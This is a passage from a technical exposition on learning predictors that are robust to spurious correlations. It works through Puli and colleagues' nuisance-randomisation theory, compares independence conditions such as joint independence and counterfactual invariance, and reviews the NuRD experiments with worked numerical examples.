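Lemma 1 shows that uncorrelating representations, those with I(Y;N|R) = 0, are safe, but other representations can be safe too. Consider a predictor that gives the disease probability 1 when the mark is visible and ½ otherwise. If the scanner variable agrees with the label a fraction s of the time, the predictor's loss is 1 − s/2 bits. This is less than the 1 bit lost by guessing on every member of the family, even though the mark isn't uncorrelating and its p⊥ predictor can do worse than guessing. If the mark is the whole input, the only uncorrelating representations are constants, so the method of Puli and colleagues gives up this small but certain gain.

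### The choice of nuisance distribution

The definition of p⊥ uses the training frequencies of the nuisance, but one could instead make every background equally common. Lemma 2 shows that this choice does not change the set of uncorrelating representations or their predictors, as long as every nuisance value in the family has positive probability.

This is because the formula for p⊥(y|r,n) above does not contain p⊥(N). R is uncorrelating exactly when that formula has the same value for every n that can occur with r. Averaging over n then gives that same value, whatever the weights.

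For a representation that isn't uncorrelating, the weights p⊥(N) matter a great deal. If 90% of hospitals in the scanner example had the good scanner, the probability of disease given no mark would be 1/11 under p⊥ instead of 1/3. On the test distribution where scanner and label agree 1% of the time, the resulting predictor would lose 1.78 bits. An analyst who works with a mixed feature may choose p⊥(N) without noticing that the choice matters.

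### When the p⊥ predictor has the best worst case

Doing no worse than guessing is a weak guarantee. Puli and colleagues also give a *minimax* result. If the full input is uncorrelating and the family contains sufficiently diverse relationships between nuisance and label, then p⊥(Y|X) is the predictor with the smallest worst-case error over the family.

The digit and colour example shows why diversity is needed. Suppose the family is symmetric, so that for every member in which colour agrees with the label a fraction s of the time, there is another in which it agrees a fraction 1 − s of the time. Swapping the two colours in any predictor's input gives a second predictor, whose error on each member equals the first predictor's error on the paired member. The average of the two predictions ignores colour, and its worst error is no higher because KL divergence is convex in the prediction. Among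 predictors that ignore colour, p(Y|digit) is the best on every member. This is the p⊥ predictor, so no predictor has a lower worst-case error.

Now suppose the family contains only agreements between 80% and 90%. As calculated earlier, the predictor that ordinary training produces at 90% has a lower log loss than the digit predictor at both ends of this range. Its loss changes linearly in between, so it is lower throughout. Lemma 1 still holds, but an analyst who used p⊥ here would accept a higher loss to protect against reversals that cannot happen.

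### A Gaussian example with two mixed features

So far, the mixed feature has been a binary one with no uncorrelating representation worth using. Puli and colleagues give a continuous example in which two mixed features combine into a good one. For any real number a, let

Y ~ N(0, 1), N ~ N(aY, 0.5), X₁ ~ N(Y − N, 1.5), X₂ ~ N(Y + N, 0.5),

where N(μ, v) denotes a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v. The number a sets the relationship between nuisance and label, and each value of a gives one member of the family. The correlation of X₁ with the label becomes negative when a exceeds 1, and that of X₂ becomes negative when a is below −1. (The paper says that X₁ reverses at a = −2, but it is X₂ that does so.)

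Write N = aY + U, where U is the nuisance's own noise with variance 0.5. Then

X₁ = (1 − a)Y − U + V₁ and X₂ = (1 + a)Y + U + V₂,

with V₁ and V₂ independent of everything else. The appendix of the paper treats the noise in the two features as independent. It isn't, because both contain U, with opposite signs. Given the label, the noise has variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of −0.5, and the covariance changes the numbers noticeably.

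When a = 1 in training, X₁ = −U + V₁ does not contain the label Y, but it still helps predict Y because adding some of it to X₂ = 2Y + U + V₂ cancels part of the shared noise U. The best prediction for Y is a normal distribution with mean 0.103 X₁ + 0.410 X₂ and variance 0.179. When this predictor is tested at a = −1, where X₁ = 2Y − U + V₁ and X₂ is pure noise, its mean squared error rises from 0.179 to 0.779.

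For a normal prediction with variance v and mean squared error m, the expected log loss is ½ ln v + m/(2v), up to a constant shared by all predictors. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Guessing uses the distribution N(0, 1), for which v and m are both 1, so it scores 0.5. The trained predictor scores −0.859 + 2.170 = 1.312, which is 0.81 nats worse. Treating the noise as independent would make the deficit 1.60 nats, but the paper's qualitative conclusion is right either way.

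The trained predictor's point estimates are better than a constant guess, with a mean squared error of 0.779 compared with 1. Its log loss is worse than the constant guess's because its predicted variance is more than four times too small. Squared error alone would therefore suggest that the features still help.

Randomising the nuisance reduces the damage but does not remove it. The label and nuisance are independent in the member with a = 0, so it can serve as p⊥. Its predictor on both features has weights 0.261 and 0.435 and variance 0.304. This predictor does worse than guessing when a is below about −2.1 or above about 5.6. The full input is not uncorrelating, because at a = 0 knowing N as well would add 0.055 nats of information about the label.

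The nuisance cancels in the sum X₁ + X₂, which equals 2Y + V₁ + V₂. The sum contains neither a nor U, so it is uncorrelating. On every member, it gains ½ ln 3 = 0.549 nats over guessing. The table compares the gains, where a negative number means worse than guessing.

| Predictor | a = 1 | a = 0 | a = −1 | a = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, fitted at a = 1 | 0.859 | 0.287 | −0.812 | −4.592 |
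| Both features, fitted at a = 0 | 0.719 | 0.595 | 0.371 | −0.374 |
| Sum of the features, p⊥ predictor | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.549 |

Restricting the predictor to the sum loses only 0.046 nats at a = 0. It loses 0.310 nats compared with the predictor fitted at a = 1 when both are evaluated there, because the sum omits a dependence that holds in that member.

The predictor fitted at a = 0 also illustrates Lemma 2. Strictly, training at a = 1 gives the nuisance a variance of 1.5, which p⊥ as defined would keep. With that variance, the p⊥ predictor on both features would do worse than guessing only when a is below about −4.3 or above about 11.8. The predictor from the sum is the same under both versions of p⊥.

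### What happens if the assumptions fail

The proof of Lemma 1 doesn't require p(Y) to stay fixed in the test distribution. If the label frequencies change, the p⊥ predictor still does at least as well as guessing with the old frequencies, but it can do worse than guessing with the new ones. Suppose one label rises from 50% to 90% in the digit example. The digit predictor still loses 0.811 bits, while guessing with the new frequencies without seeing the digit would lose 0.469. The best predictor from the digit under the new frequencies would lose 0.399.

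*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which studies text classifiers, also makes the general point that a change in prevalence can alter the best predictor from an observed representation even though the causal mechanism stays the same. A stronger independence condition does not prevent this kind of problem. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) considers *provenance shift*, a change in how the label relates to the source of the data. If a model's predictions are independent of the source given the label, their distribution depends only on how the model treats each label and on P(Y), so its error can still change when P(Y) does. If the new label frequencies are known, one can correct for the change by multiplying each p⊥(y|r) by the ratio of the new frequency of y to the old one, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. An uncorrelating representation remains uncorrelating after this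 correction, which does not involve N.

A change in p(X|Y,N) is more serious, since the proof relies on R having the same distribution given Y and N at test. If the digit's agreement with the label fell from 75% to 25%, the digit would still be uncorrelating under the training version of p⊥, but its predictor would have a log loss of 1.604 bits. Any unrecorded factor that affects the input can cause such a change. If U now stands for this factor, p(X|Y,N) is an average of p(X|Y,N,U) over p(U|Y,N), so it can change when p(U|Y,N) does. A new make of camera can therefore violate the assumption even if the physics of photography is the same. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) describes an analogous failure for methods that predict from the causes of the label. Even if the label's distribution given all its causes is stable, its distribution given the observed causes can shift when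 the unobserved ones change in relation to them.

The assumption's plausibility also depends on the direction of causation. It is plausible when the label produces the features, as an animal's species produces its appearance in a photograph, but much less so when the features produce the label. Suppose a feature A and the nuisance N are independent fair coins, and the label Y is 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.4N. If we reweight the data so that all four combinations of Y and N are equally common, A equals 1 in about 60% of the cases with N = 0 but only about 40% of those with N = 1. The reweighting makes N independent of Y but dependent on A, so A is not uncorrelating under the reweighted distribution p⊥.

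*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) demonstrates this effect in a simulation where both variables cause the label. For a different causal graph, it proves that features independent of the nuisance given the label remain so after balancing. So an analyst needs to know which graph applies before treating p⊥ as an improvement. In the A-and-N example, p(X|Y,N) also changes if A and N become correlated at test time, because p(A|Y,N) is proportional to p(A|N) p(Y|A,N) by Bayes' rule.

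Positivity fails outright in some datasets. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) divides images into groups by label and spurious attribute, and notes that in extreme cases some groups are absent from training. If every training cow stands on grass and every penguin on snow, the data contain no information about p(X|cow, snow). The data then don't determine p⊥, which gives half its weight to unobserved combinations when there are equal numbers of each animal. The same problem arises when a nuisance value, such as a beach, first appears at test time.

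A follow-up, *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli and colleagues, 2024), tries to relax the need to record the nuisance for each training example. It uses knowledge of which part of an input carries its meaning, and corrupts that part. Training a model on the corrupted inputs makes it possible to identify where nuisances drive predictions, and the method then adjusts for them. The tasks include detecting an enlarged heart in chest X-rays.

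Sometimes a variable correlated with the nuisance can be used in its place. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) analyses Gaussian data with one feature equal to the nuisance plus noise and another equal to the label minus the nuisance plus noise. As in the example above, adding the two features cancels the nuisance. The paper assumes that the nuisance is unmeasured, but that a contextual variable correlated with it is available and affects the features only through the label and the nuisance. Under these assumptions, imposing the independence requirement on the contextual variable is equivalent to imposing it on the nuisance. The equivalence relies on the Gaussian model, in which a single correlation fully describes the relationship between two variables.

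## Stricter independence requirements and what they cost

The uncorrelating condition lets a representation keep information about the nuisance, as a representation of colour alone does. This can look like a weak safeguard, and many methods require more, such as that the representation contain no information about the nuisance. Stricter conditions leave fewer representations to rank, which makes ranking easier, but sometimes exclude every useful one.

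### Joint independence

A representation is *jointly independent* if the pair (Y,R) is independent of N under p⊥. The chain rule splits the relevant information in two ways:

I(Y,R;N) = I(R;N) + I(Y;N|R)
= I(Y;N) + I(R;N|Y).

None of these terms can be negative, so by the first line, joint independence means that R is uncorrelating and that I(R;N) = 0. Joint independence therefore implies the uncorrelating condition. The converse fails when R is the colour alone, because then I(Y;N|R) = 0 but I(R;N) = 1 bit.

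In the second line, I(Y;N) is zero under p⊥, so joint independence reduces to I(R;N|Y) = 0, which is the separation criterion with a nuisance in place of an environment. Whether this holds depends only on p(R|Y,N), which every member of the family shares. Given positivity, it holds under p⊥ exactly when it holds in the training data, so an analyst can test it on the training data without estimating p⊥. The uncorrelating condition can't be tested this way. For example, the digit is uncorrelating under p⊥, but in the training data the colour adds 0.412 bits about the label beyond what the digit provides.

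### One number for every test distribution

If R is jointly independent, its distribution given the label doesn't depend on the nuisance. The joint distribution of label and representation is then p(Y) p(R|Y) on every member, whatever happens to p(N|Y). The best predictor from R is the same everywhere, and its log loss is always H(Y) − I(Y;R). Subtracting H(Y|X) and reversing the sign gives Lemma 4 of Puli and colleagues:

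performance on a test member = I(Y;R) under p⊥ − I(Y;X) on that member.

The last term doesn't involve R, so jointly independent representations are ranked by I(Y;R) alone, in the same order on every member. For the digit, the formula gives 0.189 − 0.601 = −0.412 bits, which matches the test error found earlier. Ordinary training on a jointly independent representation also finds the p⊥ predictor, because the two conditionals are equal.

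Uncorrelating representations are only partially ordered. Suppose the nuisance is a number that is equally likely to be negative or not under p⊥, and a feature b agrees with the label 90% of the time when the nuisance is negative and is a coin flip otherwise. The input contains b, the sign of the nuisance and the digit from before, which is always 75% reliable.

Both the pair (b, sign) and the digit are uncorrelating. On a member where the nuisance is negative a fraction q of the time, the p⊥ predictor from (b, sign) gains 0.531q bits over guessing, while the digit predictor gains 0.189 bits whatever q is. The pair is better when q is above about 36% and the digit is better below that, so no single number can rank them correctly on every member.

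Puli and colleagues compare such representations by *blocking*. R₂ blocks R₁ if I(Y;R₁|N,R₂) = 0 under p⊥, meaning R₁ adds no information about the label once R₂ and the nuisance are known. If both are uncorrelating and R₂ blocks R₁, then R₂ performs at least as well on every member. Here neither the pair nor the digit blocks the other. All three features together block both, and a predictor using all three performs at least as well on every member as one using either the pair or the digit alone.

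### What joint independence can throw away

Without the digit, the input is only b and the sign of the nuisance. Puli and colleagues use this example in Theorem 2 to prove that the best uncorrelating representation can outperform every jointly independent one.

Under p⊥, the whole input is uncorrelating because the size of the nuisance adds no information about the label once its sign is known. The input carries 0.531 bits about the label when the nuisance is negative, which is half the time, and none otherwise, for an average of 0.266 bits.

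Every jointly independent representation carries zero information about the label. When the nuisance isn't negative, nothing in the input depends on the label, so the representation has the same distribution for both labels. Joint independence requires that distribution to stay the same when the nuisance is negative, so the representation is independent of the label there too.

The published proof is longer and establishes only a strict gap. It shows that any representation as good as the full input must determine p⊥(Y=1|X). That probability is 0.9 or 0.1 when the nuisance is negative and 0.5 otherwise, so it reveals the nuisance's sign.

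The same thing happens in the scanner example. The pair (mark, scanner) provides 0.5 bits of information, but every jointly independent representation of that pair provides none, because the poor scanner never shows a mark.

Both examples follow from a general limit. For a jointly independent R and any nuisance value n, under p⊥,

I(Y;R) = I(Y;R|N=n) ≤ I(Y;X|N=n).

The equality holds because the nuisance is independent of the pair (Y,R), and the inequality follows from the data processing inequality. A jointly independent representation can therefore be no more informative about Y than the input is at its least informative nuisance value. For an uncorrelating representation, I(Y;R) is the average of I(Y;R|N=n) over nuisance values, so values where R is more informative can offset those where it is less informative.

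If b agreed with the label 60% of the time when the nuisance wasn't negative, instead of 50%, the limit would be 0.029 bits. A noisy encoder could reach it by randomly flipping b in 37.5% of the cases with a negative nuisance, which would lower b's agreement with the label in those cases from 90% to 60%. This would make the representation jointly independent, but only by making b as unreliable in those cases as it is in the rest.

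The problem remains if we require only that a predictor have the same loss on every member. In the original example, no predictor can average below 1 bit when the nuisance is never negative. Members of the family can come arbitrarily close to that condition, so a predictor with constant loss can't beat guessing on any of them. The predictor from (b, sign) beats guessing on every member, but its advantage shrinks towards zero as negative values become rare. A user who cares only about the worst case would see almost no difference between the two predictors.

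### Counterfactual invariance

Joint independence concerns distributions, but one can also ask about individual inputs, such as whether a patient's scan would have given the same representation if the hospital had used its other scanner. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines this kind of invariance for predictors, and the definition also applies to representations. Let X(n) be the input that would have occurred with the nuisance set to n and all else unchanged. A representation r is *counterfactually invariant* if r(X(n)) = r(X(n′)) for all n and n′, with probability 1. The definition is motivated by stress tests, such as changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and checking that the predicted sentiment stays the same.

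The implications of counterfactual invariance for the data depend on which variables cause which. In the *anti-causal* structure, the label and the nuisance both influence the input, as a film's star rating and its genre both influence the text of a review. The label and the nuisance may be associated because of a common cause or because of how the sample was selected. The input is X = g(Y,N,U), where U is everything else that influences it and is independent of (Y,N). If R is counterfactually invariant, changing N in this formula never changes R, so R depends only on Y and U. Once Y is known, U gives no information about N, so I(R;N|Y) = 0. Counterfactual invariance therefore implies joint independence under p⊥.

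The converse fails because two mechanisms can produce the same distribution. Suppose each of two scanners misreads a quarter of the sick patients and a quarter of the healthy ones, but no patient is misread by both. The reading is 75% reliable on both scanners, so it is jointly independent of the scanner. But switching scanners would change the reading for half of the patients. No dataset with one scan per patient could reveal this, so Veitch and colleagues describe the independence as necessary but not sufficient.

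If the input causes the label, the inclusion itself fails. An example is predicting how many "helpful" votes a product review will get from its text, with the review's sentiment as the nuisance. Here Veitch and colleagues derive different conditions:

- If label and nuisance share an unobserved cause and nobody has selected the sample, counterfactual invariance implies I(R;N) = 0 in the data as collected.
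- If the association comes from selection alone and is *purely spurious*, it implies I(R;N|Y) = 0. Purely spurious means that the nuisance, together with the part of the input it doesn't affect, tells you everything the input could about the label.

In the earlier example, A and N both raise the probability of the label. Setting N to another value doesn't change A, so A is counterfactually invariant, but it isn't even uncorrelating after reweighting.

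A similar problem arises if the recorded nuisance is only a symptom of the real one. Puli and colleagues use the border of a chest X-ray as the nuisance because scanners alter the whole image. Replacing the border pixels wouldn't change the centre, so a representation that crops the border away is counterfactually invariant to it. But the scanner has also altered the centre, so the centre can still depend on the border given the label. Veitch and colleagues list such common causes as their main limitation, because enforcing independence then discards more information than invariance requires. In the X-ray case, discarding more is desirable because the scanner's traces in the lungs may also cause errors at test time.

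In 2021, they trained BERT, a small language model by current standards, with a penalty for dependence between prediction and nuisance. In one test, they marked the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews to encode an artificial nuisance, then switched the marks. With a penalty on I(R;N|Y)-type dependence, which matches the anti-causal structure, 1.4% of predicted labels changed, compared with 2.8% for the best result with the I(R;N)-type penalty. On anti-causal data with real sentiment words, the mismatched penalty made predictions more sensitive to changes in those words, so choosing the wrong causal direction may be worse than using no penalty.

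If counterfactual inputs are available, one can use them directly instead of an independence condition. Veitch and colleagues considered such examples hard to obtain for many kinds of text. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) prompts a language model to produce them at test time by changing only the parts of the text that express the nuisance. For example, the model would change the names and pronouns in a biography but not the description of the person's work. This replaces an assumption about the data with the assumption that the language model preserves everything relevant to the label.

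### Marginal independence after reweighting

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, penalise dependence between R and N alone. They do so under p⊥, which they call the unconfounded distribution. For a binary label and nuisance, they give each training example the weight

u(y,n) = p(y) p(n) / p(y,n),

so that rare combinations count for more. The penalty is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between the weighted distributions of R at the two nuisance values. MMD takes a large class of functions and finds the one whose averages differ most between two distributions. With a rich enough class, it is zero only if the distributions are identical, so a penalty of zero means I(R;N) = 0 under p⊥.

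Independence from the nuisance doesn't by itself make a representation safe. In the example behind Theorem 2, b alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at every nuisance value, so I(R;N) = 0. But b isn't uncorrelating, because knowing the nuisance as well as b would add 0.147 bits about the label. Under p⊥, b agrees with the label 70% of the time, and its predictor gains 0.119 bits over guessing. On members of the family where the nuisance is almost never negative, the agreement drops to about 50% and the loss rises to 1.126 bits. The predictor is worse than guessing whenever the nuisance is negative in less than about 26% of cases.

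Makar and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the input contains a feature X* which carries all of the label's influence, which the nuisance doesn't affect, and which some function can recover exactly from X. In the digit-and-colour example, X* is the digit. Under this assumption, p⊥(Y|X,N) = p⊥(Y|X*), so the full input is uncorrelating and contains no more information about the label than X*. Since X* is jointly independent, requiring joint independence loses no information about the label. The losses in the previous examples arise because the nuisance determines how well a feature reveals the label, so no X* exists.

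Their Proposition 2 bounds the rise in loss from p⊥ to any other member by twice the permitted MMD, if R determines the label exactly. Under this condition, I(Y;N|R) = 0, so marginal independence implies joint independence. The feature b has zero MMD, but its loss varies between members, which is possible only because b doesn't determine the label.

The weights are just as important. Digit and colour are dependent in the training data, so an unweighted penalty would discourage the representation from using the digit. In that data, the only non-constant deterministic representation independent of the colour is an indicator of whether digit and colour agree. This indicator carries no information about the label, so the unweighted requirement would remove all information useful for predicting it.

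A chest X-ray experiment from the same paper shows a milder version of this. The task was to detect pneumonia, with sex as the nuisance. In the training data, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. In the shifted test data, half of each group had it. The scores are AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random pneumonia case above a random healthy one.

| Method | AUROC, shifted test | AUROC, no shift |
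|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Weights only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Unweighted penalty on dependence between R and N | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Penalty on dependence between R and N given Y | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Weights and penalty together | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The penalty given Y corresponds to joint independence, so in theory it should have done well without weights. Makar and colleagues suspect that it is hard to estimate because it requires dividing each training batch by label as well as by sex. The results are averages over five runs with networks from that period, and some differences are small, but they suggest that two conditions that agree in an infinite sample can perform differently in training.

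### Choosing how strict to be

The examples from this section show where the conditions come apart. Independence is under p⊥ in every column.

| Representation | R independent of N | Uncorrelating | Jointly independent | Counterfactually invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scan reading, scanners wrong on different patients | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| b with the sign of the nuisance | No | Yes | No | No |
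| b alone | Yes | No | No | No |

A stricter condition has practical advantages. If an X* exists, excluding representations that depend on the nuisance makes the search smaller without excluding the best predictor. In an image task where Makar and colleagues drew the training data from p⊥, their penalty improved performance even without a shift, which they attribute to this smaller search. A jointly independent representation is also less sensitive to errors in the weights. Suppose imperfect weighting left the sign of the nuisance agreeing with the label 60% of the time. When b is uninformative, a predictor from (b, sign) would learn to give 60% probability to the label that matches the sign, while a predictor from a jointly independent representation would not change.

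Invariance may also be a goal in itself. If N is a protected attribute such as sex or race, counterfactual invariance is called *counterfactual fairness*. Independence between predictions and N is *demographic parity*, and the same independence given the label is *equalised odds*. Veitch and colleagues show that counterfactual fairness implies one or the other, depending on the causal structure, but leave open whether it is the right ethical standard. Someone who wants equal error rates for two groups might give up information to get them. The limit above still applies. If scans are less informative for one group, equalised odds holds the other group's predictions to that lower standard too.

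There is less reason to accept this loss for a nuisance with no moral significance, such as a scanner model. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge in Theorem 4.4 that the best counterfactually invariant predictor doesn't in general have the best worst-case performance, because it ignores features that involve both label and nuisance even when they help in every domain. An uncorrelating representation can use those features, provided that the nuisance value can still be identified from the test input and p(X|Y,N) hasn't changed. Puli and colleagues nevertheless impose joint independence during training, to keep the optimiser from settling on functions of the nuisance that carry no information about the label.

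## Learning the representation from data

An uncorrelating representation with its p⊥ predictor never does worse than guessing, but this is true even of a constant representation, so an algorithm needs a way to pick a good representation. Puli and colleagues use blocking to do this. They call an uncorrelating representation R* *maximally blocking* if it blocks every other uncorrelating representation. Such an R* performs at least as well as any other uncorrelating representation on every member of the family.

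Nobody can check blocking against every possible representation. Theorem 1 of the same paper replaces it with a quantity that a computer can maximise. For any uncorrelating R, under p⊥,

I(Y;R*) − I(Y;R) = I(Y;R*|N,R) ≥ 0.

Since R and R* are both uncorrelating, H(Y|R) = H(Y|N,R) and H(Y|R*) = H(Y|N,R*). Since R* blocks R, H(Y|R*) also equals H(Y|N,R,R*), and subtracting it from H(Y|R) gives the result. So R* has the most information about the label under p⊥. Any other uncorrelating representation with the same amount makes the right-hand side zero, so it blocks R* in turn and performs equally well everywhere. With the coloured digits, the full input is maximally blocking and has 0.189 bits of information about the label under p⊥. The digit alone has the same amount, and its p⊥ predictor is just as good.

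If a maximally blocking representation exists, it is therefore enough to find the uncorrelating representation with the most information about the label under p⊥. *Nuisance-Randomised Distillation* (NuRD) attempts this by first approximating p⊥ from the training data, then training a representation and a predictor on that approximation.

### Approximating p⊥

The reweighting version of NuRD uses the identity

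p⊥(Y,N,X) = [p(Y) / p_tr(Y|N)] · p_tr(Y,N,X),

so each training example gets the weight p(Y)/p_tr(Y|N). (Makar and colleagues use the same weights in a different form.) When the colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, an example in which they agree has weight 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and one in which they disagree has weight 0.5/0.1, or 5. The disagreeing tenth of the data then carries half of the total weight, as p⊥ requires.

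This reduces the effective sample size, commonly measured as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, to 36% of the original number of examples. If the colour agreed with the label 99% of the time, the effective sample size would be 4% of the original.

If the nuisance is a binary colour, one can estimate p_tr(Y|N) by counting. If it is a border of several hundred pixels, no two examples share a value, so NuRD trains a neural network to predict the label from the nuisance. A flexible network can memorise its training examples and give probability 1 to the label of each. Every weight is then p(Y), which depends only on the label, so NuRD's first step leaves the relationship between nuisance and label unchanged.

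*Cross-fitting* prevents this by splitting the data into K parts and computing the weights for each part with a network trained only on the others. The network can't have memorised the labels it has to predict, because they weren't in its training data.

The network can still be overconfident. Suppose it gives 99% to the label that the colour indicates, when the true figure is 90%. The weights become 0.505 for examples where the colour and label agree and 50 for those where they disagree, so the colour agrees with the label 8% of the time in the weighted data. The weighting has replaced the original correlation with a slightly stronger one in the opposite direction. Puli and colleagues warn that deep networks tend to inflate probabilities, and suggest calibration-focused losses or averaging several networks.

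The generative version of NuRD learns a model of p(X|Y,N) instead. It draws a label and a nuisance independently from the training data, then generates an input for that pair. This avoids extreme weights, but the generated inputs have to be good enough for a classifier trained on them to work on real inputs.

### Estimating dependence with a classifier

The second step, called distillation, maximises

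E[log p_θ(Y|R)] − λ · (information penalty),

with both terms computed under the approximate p⊥. The first term is the log likelihood of a predictor with parameters θ. At its best, it equals I(Y;R) − H(Y), so raising it raises the information in R. The penalty discourages dependence on the nuisance, and λ sets how much that matters.

The penalty involves probabilities of high-dimensional variables, which are hard to estimate directly. NuRD uses the *density-ratio trick*, which turns the problem into classification. Take the triples (Y,R,N) from the weighted data, and make an equal number of fake triples by replacing each nuisance with one drawn at random from the dataset. Then train a second network, called the *critic*, to distinguish real triples from fake ones. The ideal critic gives a triple the probability

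c = p(y,r,n) / [p(y,r,n) + p(y,r) p(n)]

of being real. Its odds, c/(1 − c), are therefore p(y,r,n) / [p(y,r) p(n)]. The average logarithm of this ratio over the real triples is I(Y,R;N), the information that label and representation together give about the nuisance.

If R is the colour, R and N match in every real triple but in only half of the fake ones. The critic should therefore give a matching triple a 2/3 probability of being real, so the odds are 2 and the information is 1 bit. If R is the digit, real and fake triples have the same distribution under p⊥, so the critic should always output 1/2, which makes the odds 1 and the information 0 bits.

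An untrained critic that always outputs ½ would also give 0, even for the colour. The penalty misses any dependence that the critic fails to detect, and the critic needs retraining whenever the representation changes. Puli and colleagues trained theirs for one or two passes through the data for each update of the representation. It was a two-layer network with 16 hidden units that took the label, the representation and a single number computed from the nuisance as input.

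### Why the penalty covers joint dependence

Penalising I(Y;N|R) follows naturally from the definition of an uncorrelating representation, but this penalty can trap the optimiser. A feature made only of nuisance and noise has zero penalty but contains no information about the label. Adding a little information about the label improves the likelihood but also creates some conditional dependence, and the increase in the penalty can outweigh the gain in likelihood.

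In the earlier Gaussian example, with a = 0 as p⊥, the features are X₁ = Y − N + V₁ and X₂ = Y + N + V₂. Their difference, X₂ − X₁ = 2N + V₂ − V₁, does not contain the label. If the weights on the features change slightly, so that the label enters with a small coefficient s while the nuisance keeps its coefficient of 2, then I(Y;R) and I(Y;N|R) both rise by s²/8 nats to leading order. The objective changes by (1 − λ)s²/8, so when λ is greater than 1, every small step away from the useless feature lowers the objective.

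The best uncorrelating feature here is the sum X₁ + X₂. To turn the difference into the sum, the optimiser has to change the sign of one weight. As that weight passes through zero, the representation is generally X₁ alone or X₂ alone. The table gives the objective at these points for λ = 20, the value Puli and colleagues use to illustrate the problem. Guessing has a log likelihood of zero.

| Representation | I(Y;R) (nats) | Objective, penalty on I(Y;N\|R) | Objective, penalty on I(Y,R;N) |
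|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ − X₁ | 0 | 0 | −6.93 |
| X₁ | 0.203 | −0.85 | −2.67 |
| X₂ | 0.347 | −3.71 | −6.58 |
| X₁ + X₂ | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.549 |

With the conditional penalty, the objective first decreases along both routes from the difference to the sum. One could start with a small λ and raise it gradually, but would then have to choose the schedule. NuRD instead penalises I(Y,R;N), which equals I(R;N) + I(Y;N|R), so a feature of the nuisance is penalised from the start. In this example, the objective then increases all the way along the route through X₁ for any positive λ.

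This replaces the uncorrelating requirement with joint independence, which excludes some useful representations, such as b with the sign of the nuisance. By Lemma 4, the most informative representation in the smaller set is still the best on every member.

A finite λ also enforces the requirement only approximately. At λ = 1, the value used in all the paper's experiments, the best linear representation in the Gaussian example is about X₁ + 1.33X₂. Compared with the plain sum, it gains 0.036 nats of information about the label but adds 0.011 nats of dependence on the nuisance. The guarantee no longer holds, even though the gain is larger than the added dependence under p⊥. The p⊥ predictor from this representation does worse than guessing when a is below about −3.8 or above about 10. At λ = 20, the ratio of the weights falls to about 1.03. Puli and colleagues advise choosing the largest λ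 at which training is stable across random seeds and the validation loss is still clearly better than guessing.

Trained networks show the same leakage. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Zhang and Ranganath used the joint penalty with λ = 1 and found that the representations predicted the nuisance less well than before but were not independent of it. They suspect that removing more of the dependence would improve their results.

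### The 2021 experiments

Puli and colleagues tested NuRD on four tasks with two equally common labels, so guessing is right half the time. In each task, the relationship between the nuisance and the label reversed at test time. NuRD had access to the nuisance only during training, and they chose models using held-out training data, without using the test distribution.

- **Gaussians.** The two features are again Y − N and Y + N plus noise, but Y is binary and the noise variances are 9 and 0.01. The second feature is therefore very precise and very tempting.
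- **Coloured digits.** These are images of zeros and ones, with the same 90% and 75% agreements as in the hand-worked example. The nuisance is the most intense pixel.
- **Waterbirds.** The task is to separate waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 90% of each kind appear on the matching background, and at test only 10% do. The nuisance is the outer border of the picture, about 23% of its pixels.
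- **Chest X-rays.** The task is to detect pneumonia. The data mix two hospital collections, so that 90% of the pneumonia images come from one and 90% of the healthy images from the other. The images are only 32 pixels wide, and the nuisance is a border of four pixels.

The figures are average accuracies over ten runs.

| Task | ERM, training → test | Reweighting NuRD, training → test | Generative NuRD, test | Reference |
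|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians | 84% → 39% | 71% → 58% | 58% | 62% |
| Coloured digits | 90% → 10% | 75% → 75% | 68% | 75% |
| Waterbirds | 91% → 66% | 85% → 83% | about chance | 90% |
| Chest X-rays | 89% → 37% | 75% → 61% | 41% | none |

The references are the best linear uncorrelating representation for the Gaussians, the best possible predictor that ignores colour for the digits, and a model trained on balanced backgrounds for the birds. The X-rays have no reference because building one would require knowing every factor that links the image to the label.

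Reweighting NuRD beats ERM by 17 to 65 percentage points at test. If a representation is jointly independent of the nuisance, its predictor has the same accuracy on every member of the family, so a drop from training to test means that the representation is not jointly independent. The digits show no drop, and the drop for the birds is within the noise. For the Gaussians, a predictor using the sum of the features should be right about 63% of the time on any member, yet NuRD scored 71% in training and 58% at test. The network was evidently still using some of the nuisance, as one would expect at λ = 1. The drop for the X-rays is about as large, though there the border may also miss some differences between the hospitals.

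The generative version reached 80% accuracy on its own generated digits, although no predictor can exceed 75% under the true p⊥. The generated images must therefore contain some information about the label that real ones don't. On the X-rays, its accuracy was 90% on generated images and 41% on real ones. Puli and colleagues suggest that the generator may make little use of the nuisance, or that its images may be too poor for the classifier to transfer to real ones. For the birds, they suspect the cause is the small training set of 3,510 images.

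The networks and datasets were small even for 2021, and the bird and X-ray test sets had 400 images each. The authors say that the X-ray accuracies are too low for clinical use.

### What the recorded nuisance has to cover

Cropping the border off an X-ray and training as usual would leave traces of the scanner in the lung region, where ERM can still use them. In the bird pictures, the central patch still contains some background, and removing it would require outlining each bird by hand. NuRD uses the border as evidence of which hospital an X-ray came from or which background a bird picture has, and weights the whole image accordingly, so the border doesn't need to contain everything spurious.

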